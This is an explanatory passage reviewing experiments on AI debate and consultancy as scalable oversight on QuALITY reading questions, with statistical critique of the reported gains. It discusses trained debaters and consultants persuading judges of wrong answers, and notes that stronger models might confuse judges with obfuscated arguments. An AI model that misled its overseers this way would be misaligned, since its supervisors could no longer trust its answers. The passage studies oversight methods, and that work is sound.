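The link between winning and accuracy is different in consultancy. A consultant has no opponent, so its win rate is simply the share of cases in which the judge accepts its answer. Suppose the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the incorrect ones, and the consultant defends each kind half the time:

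win rate = (a + b) / 2

judge accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

A consultant that wins every time has a = b = 1, which makes the judge's accuracy exactly 50%. At a win rate of 90%, accuracy can't exceed 60%. Arnesen and colleagues point out that the judge in the earlier study by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy had to be low. When a chart shows accuracy falling as consultants grow more persuasive, the fall is therefore partly due to arithmetic, at least at high win rates. The win rate of Arnesen and colleagues' own consultants rose only from 36% to about 50%, where this limit doesn't apply. It never applies to debate, because one copy of the model wins whenever the other loses.

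None of these formulas applies directly to debates between a proposer and a critic. The proposer chooses its own answer, so it may win more often because it has become more persuasive or better at solving the problems.

### Detecting progress behind a flat reward

The proposer's win rate in self-play need not be 50%, because the two copies of the model have different roles. Still, a win rate that stays flat during training is ambiguous. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, matching each checkpoint in one role with opponents from the same point in training, from 5% of the run earlier, and from 5% of the run later. They plotted the proposer's win rates as a heatmap, with proposers in the columns and critics in the rows.

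The invented figures below show what such a chart looks like when both players improve at the same pace. Dashes mark pairings more than 5% apart, which the experiment left out.

| | Proposer at 10% of training | Proposer at 15% | Proposer at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critic at 10%** | 60% | 66% | – |
| **Critic at 15%** | 54% | 60% | 66% |
| **Critic at 20%** | – | 54% | 60% |

Self-play results lie on the diagonal, where the win rate is always 60%. Later proposers win more against the same critic, as each row shows, so the proposer is improving. The critic is improving too, because the same proposer wins less against later critics as you read down a column. If both had stopped learning, every cell would show about 60%.

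In the actual heatmap, from a run that limited critiques to 100 words, the proposer's win rate rose along the rows until about 40% of the way through training, but decreased down the columns only until about 25%. After these points the patterns became inconsistent, which suggests that the critic stopped improving before the proposer did. The share of the proposer's answers that were correct on held-out problems also levelled off around 40% of the way through training, which supports the estimate of when its learning slowed.

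Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of players cycling through strategies, but their test could detect only fast cycles. Each checkpoint played only opponents from nearby points in the run, so the heatmap can't show whether a critic from early in training would beat a proposer from near the end. A full round-robin, like the one Arnesen and colleagues ran, includes such pairings.

### Other measures of optimisation pressure

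Win rate is one of several ways to track how hard a procedure has pushed a model towards winning. The simplest is to count training steps. Step counts put the checkpoints of a single run in order, but they are a poor way to compare runs. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, for example, each step of debate trained the proposer much less than a step of the single-player version, because debate used a lower learning rate and shared batches. The step count also keeps rising after a model stops improving, which the heatmap suggests happened for more than half of that run.

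Some debaters are strengthened by best-of-N, in which a scoring model picks the most persuasive of N candidate arguments. The measure of their skill is N, which is exact and easy to control. But the effect of raising N depends on how much the candidates differ and how well the scoring model predicts what will persuade the judge. If a model keeps repeating itself, sixteen candidates are little better than one.

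Training and selection can both be measured by how far they move the new model, π, from the original, π_ref. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the speeches y that the new model writes. Direct preference optimisation uses the same logarithm as its score. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000, so a debater stays fairly close to the original model even with a very large number of samples. Training has no such limit, which is one reason to be careful about using best-of-N experiments to predict its effects.

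Distance measures how much a model has changed, but not whether the change helps it win. A debater that starts writing in rhyme has changed a lot but may be no more persuasive. Win rate measures success directly and can compare debaters made by different methods, so Khan and colleagues could rank best-of-N debaters alongside ones that revised their arguments after criticism. It also requires no answer key, so a developer could track it on questions that nobody can answer, where judge accuracy is impossible to calculate.

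### A win rate depends on the judge and the opponents

A debater's win rate measures how well it persuades a particular judge, which can depend on things unrelated to the quality of its arguments. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for speeches of 100, 200 or 300 words and found that longer speeches earned higher Elo ratings from GPT-4-Turbo. Without a length limit, a model could appear more skilled just by writing more, so they rejected any speech shorter than 70 words or longer than 150.

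*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* raises the concern that a judge's existing opinions may also affect how open the judge is to persuasion. The study therefore has a language model separately compare individual arguments on criteria such as relevance, clarity and supporting evidence. This removes some of the influence of the debate format, but the model may bring biases of its own.

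Ratings also depend on the judge. When Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge the same matches as GPT-4-Turbo, some debaters ranked differently. The stronger judges produced a wider range of ratings, probably because they could more easily tell good arguments from bad ones. Ratings from model judges may not reflect what persuades people. Model judges rated two of the weaker debaters 139 Elo points apart, but human judges responded to them similarly. Arnesen and colleagues checked their ratings with a second, untrained judge, which largely agreed with the first about the debaters.

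A win rate depends on the opponents as much as on the judge. The trained model's 67% is relative to the average of the checkpoints in its tournament, which all come from one training run. The same debater would have scored about 82% if the average opponent had been as weak as the model before self-play, and 50% if it had been as strong as the trained model itself. The 67% is useful for comparing checkpoints from a single run, but it can't be compared with a win rate from another tournament or used to predict how the model would do against a debater trained differently.

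Elo also assumes that skill is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. But three debaters could form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each beating one opponent 70% of the time and losing to the other equally often. Elo would give all three the same rating and predict a 50% win rate for every match, when the true rate is 70% or 30%. In self-play training, a model could keep beating its recent checkpoints while cycling through the same strategies.

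*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language-model judges contradict themselves in this way. The judges compared pairs of model answers to ordinary instructions rather than debates. On single instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent in about 4% to 8% of cases, compared with 21% to 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. Averaging over many instructions removed most of these contradictions. Across 20 models and the full set of instructions, GPT-4-Turbo produced no complete cycles, only small departures from what Elo would predict. For instance, it rated one model level with a second, which beat a third 68% of the time. Elo would predict that the first also beats the third 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

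Even these small departures from transitivity changed rankings based on a single opponent. When Xu and colleagues ranked the 20 models by win rate against one baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Rankings from a round-robin tournament agreed better with human preferences, which supports using a tournament to rank checkpoints too. But debate may be less transitive than these comparisons, because debaters respond to each other and a style that beats one opponent may fail against another. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, non-transitive results were most common among models of similar ability. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are usually very similar, so a difference of a few Elo points between them may mean very little.

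## What did the first tests with stronger debaters find?

The first tests of debate on QuALITY's hard reading questions used human debaters and human judges, and debate did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a text to write one convincing argument for the correct answer to a question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text then chose between the two answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. A single turn gives neither side a chance to expose the other's errors, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

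In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a much better result on questions from the same collection. They recruited debaters from New York University's debate team, and their judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to longer, more flexible and more interactive debates, in which the judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop. They also introduced the design, copied by later experiments, in which the judge can't see the story. The judge has to rely on the debaters, so good arguments can raise accuracy more.

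The experiments also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared judges who read arguments with judges who read none, while Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. In the second study, judges were more accurate with debate, and the debates were only 68% as long as the consultancies. Consultancy is an easier baseline to beat, because the consultant is trying to mislead the judge half the time. Still, the 84% accuracy with debate is probably a real gain over no help, because people in a later experiment with similar questions were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and two answers.

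Michael and colleagues also found the first sign that debaters' skill matters. They ran debates and consultancies with both people and GPT-4. The people were more skilled, and judges were more accurate with them than with GPT-4 in debates, but less accurate in consultancies. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, but two kinds of debater are not enough to establish a trend, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

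### Training Claude to debate

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early attempt to train debaters by reinforcement learning. In previous work at Anthropic, the models had ignored their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan reduced the debate to one opening argument per side. Neither debater saw the other's argument, though each could try to answer the most obvious objections in advance. The debaters and the judge all started as fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. The judge could not see the story.

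Each argument's reward was the judge's logit for its answer minus the logit for the other answer. Logits are the raw scores that a language model turns into probabilities. If the judge gave the first answer 80% and the second 20%, the first argument's reward was about +1.39 and the second's was about −1.39. This difference is the log-odds, so the reward for the favored answer keeps growing as the judge approaches certainty. Arnesen and colleagues later found that using the judge's confidence directly as the reward worked better in their own form of training.

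Training made the debaters more persuasive. Later checkpoints had higher Elo ratings than earlier ones, and best-of-N selection raised them further. Radhakrishnan also read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and the debater seemed to be getting better at choosing evidence and ways to argue for its answer.

Judge accuracy on 500 held-out questions also rose, from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, but this gain came from training the judge to predict the correct answers, which Radhakrishnan was also doing in this run. The two figures compare an early judge with a later one across the same range of debaters. A second judge, trained on the same questions without any arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about how to evaluate arguments, not just how to guess answers.

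With any given version of the judge, more persuasive debaters had no strong effect on accuracy. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models were not yet capable enough for the effect to appear. Another possibility is that training helped both sides about equally.

### Strengthening a debater without training

Best-of-N takes less compute than reinforcement learning and still lets researchers test how a judge copes with stronger debaters. At each turn, the debater generates N candidate arguments, and a preference model picks the most persuasive one to show the judge. Researchers were still using the method in 2026 to strengthen proposers and critics.

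Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model, which, like the judge, had no access to the story. Both debaters write at the same time, so the opponent's real argument was not yet available, and the preference model read each candidate argument next to a placeholder in which the opponent only claims to be right. The candidate's score was the log probability that the preference model would pick the debater's answer. In one debate, two candidates argued that the narrator of a story does not admire a supposed alien called Gorb. The preference model gave that answer a probability of 99.98% after the first candidate and about 95% after the second, so the first went into the debate. Almost any argument looks convincing against such a weak opponent, so the choice can depend on small differences in score.

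Returns diminish quickly as N increases. If the preference model ranks the candidates perfectly and they are independent of one another, the winner will on average be better than N / (N + 1) of what the debater would normally write. That is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 97% for N = 32. Khan and colleagues' tournament results fit this pattern. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, GPT-3.5-Turbo with four samples beat the same model with one sample 62% of the time, while GPT-4-Turbo with 16 samples beat the same model with 32 samples 50.5% of the time. The version with 32 samples also wrote more randomly, which may have offset some of its advantage.

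Khan and colleagues also strengthened some debaters with critique-and-refine. A critic model that has read the story writes several critiques of a draft argument, a preference model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft. This helped, but less than best-of-N for the same computation. A debater that writes four drafts, receives eight critiques and writes four revisions uses 16 model calls, but it was less persuasive than one that used all 16 to write separate arguments. Khan and colleagues conclude that it is harder to write a useful critique than to recognise a good argument. Critiques also made concessions more common, because a debater defending a wrong answer might receive an objection it could not answer.

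### More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges

Khan and colleagues used these methods to make 20 debaters of varying strength from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. The debates had three rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only verified ones. Consultants could write twice as many words per round as each debater, to keep the total amount of text equal.

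The main comparison used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 as both debater and consultant. The human judges were 21 paid workers who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

The last figure for people comes from the original QuALITY readers and is probably too low for this experiment, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. For the model judge, debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between having no help and reading the whole story, while consultancy closed about 13%. The sample of 47 questions is small, but debate also beat consultancy for every model judge in a run with 400 questions.

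Many of the judges' remaining errors came from mistakes by the debaters. Khan and colleagues read every transcript where a human judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 67% of the debate transcripts, the debater with the correct answer had used evidence poorly, often by leaving out a quotation that would have proved its case or refuted its opponent. A stronger debater might have found that quotation, so judges should become more accurate as debaters improve, unless the improvement helps the debater with the wrong answer just as much.

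The ratings suggest that debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one, and that this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. In the earlier formula, this means *c* rose more than *w*.

Khan and colleagues then had each debater argue against a copy of itself and found a strong correlation between the debater's rating and the judge's accuracy. They took the ratings from one set of 291 questions and measured accuracy on another set of 400, so the correlation isn't due to a few questions that suited certain debaters. Accuracy also tended to rise with debater rating when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the debates, although GPT-4-Turbo was a more accurate judge at every level of debater skill.

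On the Elo scale, a judge accuracy of 76% corresponds to a lead of about 200 points for the debater with the correct answer. GPT-4-Turbo has about the same lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo when both use best-of-16 (141 and −60, averaged over the three judges). By this rough measure, arguing for the correct answer helped a debater about as much as being the stronger of these two models.

People were also less accurate when judging weaker debaters. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo or Claude 2.1, accuracy fell below the 86% to 92% that people had reached in all the earlier batches with GPT-4 models. Each batch used different questions, so harder questions may explain some of the drop.

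### Two doubts about the trend

Arnesen and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether accuracy rises or falls with skill among the strongest debaters, those at the level of GPT-4. The overall trend therefore depends heavily on the difference between weak and strong models. But GPT-4-Turbo is also a better reader than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it may help the judge by finding the right passage rather than by arguing more persuasively. Debate training makes a single model more persuasive, so the most relevant evidence compares versions of the same model. Khan and colleagues found that judge accuracy rose with best-of-N within a model, but this depended on the preference model used to select arguments. GPT-4-Turbo was both the preference model and the judge. When they selected arguments with GPT-4-Base instead, accuracy was lower and less strongly linked to skill.

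The second doubt concerns the comparison with consultancy, where judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be honest start out bad at defending wrong answers, so selection has more room to improve those arguments. Arnesen and colleagues object that the judge was also gullible. If it agreed with the strongest consultant 90% of the time and was right in 54% of cases, it would have accepted 94% of the correct answers and 86% of the wrong ones. Almost any method that presents both sides would look good compared with consultancy under such a judge, so the 22-point gap between debate and consultancy overstates debate's advantage. The gap was ten points with human judges, who were harder to mislead, and this is probably a fairer estimate of how much the opponent improves accuracy.

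### Beyond the reading test

Debate was much less successful when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Khan and colleagues tested this on ten standard benchmarks, with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate beat simpler ways of answering the questions on only one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Having GPT-4 debate before a weaker judge, Claude 2, did not help either.

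Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied this more thoroughly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, two years before the Gemini training experiment. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three, including QuALITY, were reading tasks in which the judge could not see the text. Five were "closed" tasks with no hidden text, covering general knowledge, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth combined text and images. The debater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

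Debate beat consultancy on both the reading and the closed tasks, whereas Khan and colleagues had shown this only on QuALITY. On the reading tasks, it also beat having the judge answer alone, except with Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. But every judge did better still when it simply read the text itself. On the closed tasks, debate gave little or no improvement over letting the judge answer alone:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
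|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

The two middle rows are the most relevant to scalable oversight, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 gained, but with this many judges and tasks, one result at p = 0.037 could easily be due to chance. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates. Training the judge might therefore help.

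Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters of different strengths: the four models and a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. Each side wrote only an opening argument. All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. On the reading tasks, this advantage seemed to grow slightly with overall rating, and stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On the closed tasks, neither trend was clear, and the debaters differed less in rating and judge accuracy. A judge that can see the whole question can rely on its own knowledge, so the quality of the arguments matters less. Kenton and colleagues describe the effect of debater strength on judge accuracy as relatively small, and weaker than in the study by Khan and colleagues.

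Some of the difference in ratings may also come from something other than skill. The Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general abilities would suggest, possibly because they give higher ratings to text from models in their own family.

The best-of-4 result was less encouraging. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose among its own four arguments by comparing them directly, without the placeholder opponent. This raised its Elo rating but did not make the judge significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate training, since best-of-N is meant to approximate the effect of training. However, four samples allow only weak selection, and Khan and colleagues had used up to 32.

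Debate looked more useful when the model could choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the transcripts in which the model had defended the answer it would have given on its own. That answer was correct on 88% of questions in the reading tasks, 84% in the closed tasks and 71% in the task with images. A judge who believed every consultant would reach the same accuracy, and the judges did tend to believe consultants whether they were right or wrong. In debate, the judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected slightly more correct ones. Rejecting wrong answers may matter more for training, because a judge who accepts them rewards the model for its existing mistakes.

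None of the debaters in these two 2024 studies had learned from winning or losing debates. They had also been trained to be honest, which may have weakened the side defending the wrong answer. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters by self-play, the judge became slightly more accurate, even though this training could have removed that weakness and made the judge less accurate.

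## Did self-play training make the judge more accurate?

Self-play training made the judge about four percentage points more accurate in the 2024 experiment. Arnesen and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration that training language models to win debates can lead to more accurate verdicts. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* had earlier tried this with Claude and found no strong effect. The new gain is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the published p-value suggests.

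### A gain of four points

The test questions came from the validation part of QuALITY's hard subset, which the debaters had not trained on. The judge had trained on human debates about some of these questions, so Arnesen and colleagues removed every question about the stories in those debates, which left 433. Two copies of each checkpoint debated the questions over two turns, and the judge counted as correct if it gave the right answer a probability above 50%.

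As the debaters' win rate rose from 31% to 67%, judge accuracy rose by four points, even though the debaters trained without an answer key. The judge did not change, so the improvement must have come from the trained debaters' speeches.

The Elo formulas give a rough estimate of how much training strengthened each side. Judge accuracy averaged 77% over all the checkpoints, and near that level a gain of four percentage points corresponds to an increase of about 39 Elo points in the correct side's lead. The debater's overall rating rose by 262 points. Both figures fit if the model gained about 280 points when defending correct answers and about 240 when defending wrong ones. By this estimate, the wrong side improved about 86% as much as the right side, and judge accuracy rose only because of the difference. The estimate is rough because it treats all questions as equally hard.

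### Consultants became more persuasive but no more helpful

The consultants were trained with the same method and also learned to persuade. The judge accepted the untrained consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's answer 50% of the time (the paper's discussion section gives 52%). Arnesen and colleagues suspect the 36% was so low because the judge had been trained on consultancies by people and GPT-4-Turbo, which made it less likely to accept answers from a much smaller model.

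Judge accuracy did not rise along with the consultants' win rate. It averaged 68% over all the checkpoints, and if it was 68% at both ends of training, the acceptance rates must have changed as follows:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts the consultant's answer | 36% | 50% |
| Judge accepts it when it is correct | 54% | 68% |
| Judge accepts it when it is wrong | 18% | 32% |
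| Judge accuracy | 68% | 68% |

The middle two rows are calculated from the other two. They show that the consultant has become more convincing, whether or not it is right. The judge's acceptance rate rose by 14 percentage points for both correct and wrong answers, so the two changes cancel out.

This contrast with debate is the paper's main argument for having an opponent, but the consultancy result is uncertain too. Arnesen and colleagues found no significant trend for consultants, which does not show that there was no trend. They also report no test of whether the debate trend was steeper than the consultancy trend, and one trend can be significant and the other not even when the two hardly differ. Consultants trained separately for a single turn showed a slight upward trend, though it was not significant.

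The judge's average accuracy was nine percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, more than twice the gain from training the debaters. Most of debate's advantage in this experiment therefore came from the judge hearing both sides rather than from the debaters' training.

### What the p-value can mean

Arnesen and colleagues report p < 10⁻⁶ for the four-point rise. If training had made no difference, fewer than one in a million experiments would produce evidence this strong. They do not say which test they used, and the obvious tests can't produce a p-value this small for a four-point rise on 433 questions.

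The simplest test treats the two accuracies as separate samples. The standard error of a single accuracy figure, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 433) ≈ 0.020

or two percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such figures is larger by a factor of √2, or about 2.9 points. A gain of four points is only 1.4 times that, which gives p ≈ 0.16. Reaching 10⁻⁶ this way would take about 5,300 questions per checkpoint.

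A better test makes use of the fact that both checkpoints debated the same questions. It ignores the questions where the verdict stayed the same and asks whether the remaining verdicts changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong. Four points on 433 questions is a net gain of about 17. The evidence would be strongest if exactly 17 verdicts changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the chance of a result this one-sided would be

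2 × 0.5¹⁷ ≈ 0.000015

Even in the best case, this is still 15 times too large. In practice, some verdicts must have gotten worse, since the debaters wrote new speeches each time. If 57 verdicts improved and 40 got worse, the net gain would again be 17, but p would be about 0.1.

The reported figure must therefore be based on more information than one verdict per question at the start and end of training. It most likely comes from a test for a trend across all the checkpoints, because elsewhere Arnesen and colleagues describe their significant results as a "relationship between debater skill and accuracy". They may also have run several debates per question or used the judge's exact confidence instead of its verdict. These are all reasonable choices, but each affects what the p-value means.

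Running more debates on the same questions reduces the effect of lucky speeches, but not the effect of luck in which questions were chosen. Some of the 433 questions are about the same story, so the set is less varied than 433 questions about different stories would be. Adding checkpoints also helps less than it appears to, because each checkpoint is trained from the previous one. If the model learns something useful by luck early in training, every later checkpoint will probably retain it, and a chart will show a steady rise that came from that one event.

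The p-value also doesn't measure how much the result would vary between training runs. All the checkpoints came from one final run, and Arnesen and colleagues report no repeats with different random seeds (the starting numbers that determine, for instance, the order of the training examples). A second run might have produced a gain of one point or seven. A p-value of 10⁻⁶ can be strong evidence that these checkpoints differ, but it doesn't show how often the same training procedure would improve the judge.

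Two other facts make the result more credible. Arnesen and colleagues chose the reward function and learning rate by how often the resulting models won, so they did not pick settings because they happened to give accurate verdicts. They also trained a separate debater for one-turn debates, and judge accuracy rose as that debater became more skilled. This is the closest the paper comes to repeating the training run, although the judge and the kind of questions were the same. Together with the main result, it makes it more likely than not that training produced a real but small improvement in judge accuracy.

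### Easy and hard questions

Training might have helped the judge only on easy questions, where it needed little help. To check this, Arnesen and colleagues had the debater from before self-play choose which of the two answers it would rather defend. They called a question easy if this debater chose the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time, and hard if it chose the wrong one.

| | Debate accuracy | Consultancy accuracy |
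|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 82.5% | 73.5% |
| Hard questions | 65.7% | 56.7% |

Debate leads by nine points in both groups, again averaged over all the checkpoints. Accuracy with debate also rose significantly with debater skill in both groups (p < 10⁻⁴ for each), while neither consultancy trend was significant. Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that debate might keep working with more powerful models.

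These p-values also could not have come from a simple comparison of the first and last checkpoints with one verdict per question. Each group would need a net gain of at least 15 questions to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁴. Together the two groups would need at least 30, which would have raised overall accuracy by almost seven points, but it rose by four.

The measure of difficulty is also crude, because a model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time. If the debater knew some answers and guessed the rest, it would have to know about 32% and guess another 34% correctly to score 66%. It would then have guessed on about half of the "easy" questions, which would be no easier than the "hard" ones. Arnesen and colleagues also point out that they had trained this model to defend an answer it was given, not to choose one.

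On the questions in the hard group, the debaters would have chosen the wrong answer themselves, but the judge chose the right one about two-thirds of the time. The judge could therefore weigh the debaters' quotations and reach a better answer than theirs, rather than just copying their answer.

### Would more training help further?

Arnesen and colleagues write that there are "indications that further optimization should yield more accurate outcomes". They base this mainly on the upward trend within the run, and also on their finding that the trend holds for both easy and hard questions. They did not train a stronger debater to see whether the trend continued.

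The data also can't show whether accuracy rose steadily or leveled off halfway through training, because each checkpoint's accuracy has a standard error of about two points and the whole rise is only four. Khan and colleagues' results, based on different models and best-of-N selection, left the same question open for debaters at the level of GPT-4.

Even if the trend continued, accuracy would rise slowly. If the judge were about 79% accurate after training, and each further gain of 262 Elo points added another 39 points to the correct side's lead, the debater would need about 1,000 more Elo points to bring the judge to 90%. It would then beat the current fully trained model in about 997 of 1,000 debates. A larger model might achieve this, and Arnesen and colleagues expect larger models and more computing power to produce much more persuasive debaters. But a model that much stronger might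 also argue differently, so the trend from this run is a poor guide to its effect on the judge.

Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge with obfuscated arguments. An eight-billion-parameter model arguing for two short turns has little opportunity to do this, and it may have failed to mislead the judge partly because its ability is limited.

### Weak debaters and a strong judge

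Debate is meant to let a weaker judge supervise stronger debaters, but in this experiment the judge was the more capable model. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between copies of Llama-3-8B, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story. With the full text, GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of similar questions correctly in the study by Khan and colleagues, while the debaters in this experiment chose the correct answer 66% of the time.

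The judge is therefore like an expert who relies on two less able assistants to find passages in a book. The expert may benefit when the assistants learn to choose better passages, because they can already tell what a passage implies. A judge that could not follow the reasoning might not benefit in the same way, a limitation that Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge.

Arnesen and colleagues also tested only reading comprehension. Kenton, Siegel and others had found debate more helpful for this than for other tasks, so the experiment used the setting where success was most likely. Arnesen and colleagues mention one encouraging preliminary result from George and others, in which GPT-3.5 supervised GPT-4-level debaters on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

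Julian Michael is similarly cautious in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk he gave after the paper appeared. He says that models are still not very good at debating or judging, and that making debate competitive will probably take as much human feedback as developers already use for ordinary training on people's ratings. He also points out that the experiments have made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the eventual aim is to make the model more accurate.

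The evidence for the improvement also comes from a single judge, the fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge the debates as well, but they used it to check which debaters won and do not report whether its verdicts became more accurate. The training may therefore have made speeches easier to evaluate for GPT-4-Turbo in particular.

### Later evidence

No one appears to have repeated the experiment. Arnesen and colleagues released their code, and the debaters started from a model that anyone can download. The judge is harder to reproduce because it is a fine-tuned version of a model available only through OpenAI's own service.

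Later studies changed several parts of the set-up at once, so they test how far the finding extends. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used code and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was on its own. The reading test probably meets this condition because the judge can't see the story. Without arguments, GPT-4-Turbo did no better than chance on Khan and colleagues' questions, so even a debater that picks the right answer 66% of the time is more accurate than the judge alone.

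Training can also make a judge's verdicts less reliable. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, a deliberately weakened judge became worse at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones as the players trained. The decline was slower when the proposer could reply to the critique. This judge could see the whole problem but was less able to solve it, a kind of gap the reading test doesn't cover.

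The closest comparison is still the earlier experiment with Claude, which also trained debaters on QuALITY. It used a larger model, reinforcement learning and only one speech per side, and any of these differences could explain why its debaters did not clearly help a fixed judge. According to *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, its debaters also quoted roughly the same amount of text throughout training, whereas Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learned to quote much more of the story.

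## Did the judge gain from evidence or from rebuttal?

The judge in the 2024 self-play experiment seems to have gained mostly from evidence. It was nine percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the two set-ups differ in several ways. In a debate, the judge hears a case for each answer and can compare the two. The speakers have also trained against an opponent, and they can answer each other in their second speeches. Arnesen and colleagues separated some of these differences by adding two set-ups that fall between consultancy and debate.

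### Between consultancy and debate

In ensembled consultancy, the consultant argues for each of the two answers in separate sessions. The judge evaluates each case without seeing the other, and the researchers average the results. Suppose the judge's confidence in the consultant is 70% when it defends the true answer and 60% when it defends the false one. Ordinary consultancy, which Arnesen and colleagues call single consultancy, counts these as one right verdict and one wrong one, so the judge scores 50% on the question. In the ensemble, 60% for the false answer amounts to 40% for the true one. If t and f are the two confidences, the combined probability of the true answer is

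(t + (1 − f)) / 2 = (0.70 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.55

and the judge counts as correct. The result is above 0.5 whenever t is greater than f. A judge that trusts everyone too much, or too little, can therefore still get the question right, as long as it finds the true case stronger.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases in one transcript and gives a single verdict. The consultants still don't see each other's speeches, so the transcript resembles a debate without rebuttals.

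| Set-up | Judge accuracy, all questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

These figures are averages over all the checkpoints, and "easy" again means that the debater would have chosen the right answer itself before self-play.

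Averaging the two one-sided verdicts added four points, although the judge read only what it would have read in single consultancy. The gain comes from questions on which the judge believed both consultants or neither. If that happened on 40% of questions, for example, a four-point gain would require the judge to have been more confident in the true side on 60% of them. This suggests that the evidence for the true answer tended to be stronger, even when the judge's separate verdicts contradicted each other.

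Showing the judge both cases together raised accuracy by another three points. The same model wrote the speeches under the same instructions, so this gain comes from comparing the cases directly. A quotation that looks convincing alone may look weak beside one that answers the question outright.

Seven of the nine points therefore require no opponent. A developer could get them by asking one model to argue both sides and showing the judge the results.

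The remaining two-point gap, between double consultancy and debate, may come from the format, the training, or both. Debaters read each other's opening speeches before writing their second ones, so they can rebut. They also trained on transcripts that contained an opponent's speeches. Arnesen and colleagues trained the consultants only to convince the judge in single consultancy, then used the same models for the ensembled and double versions.

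The gap is also small, and nearly all of it comes from the hard questions, where debate leads by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones. An opponent may matter most when the evidence is misleading enough to fool the debater itself. But there were only about 147 hard questions, so 3.7 points is about five questions per checkpoint.

### Debates without rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues also trained separate models to debate for a single turn. Both sides speak at the same time, so neither can answer the other. The judge was as accurate with these debates as with two-turn debates.

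This result is awkward for the theory. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the idea that a lie is easier to refute than to tell, but here the judge did just as well when the debaters could not refute each other. Arnesen and colleagues accept that refutation does not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions in their experiment.

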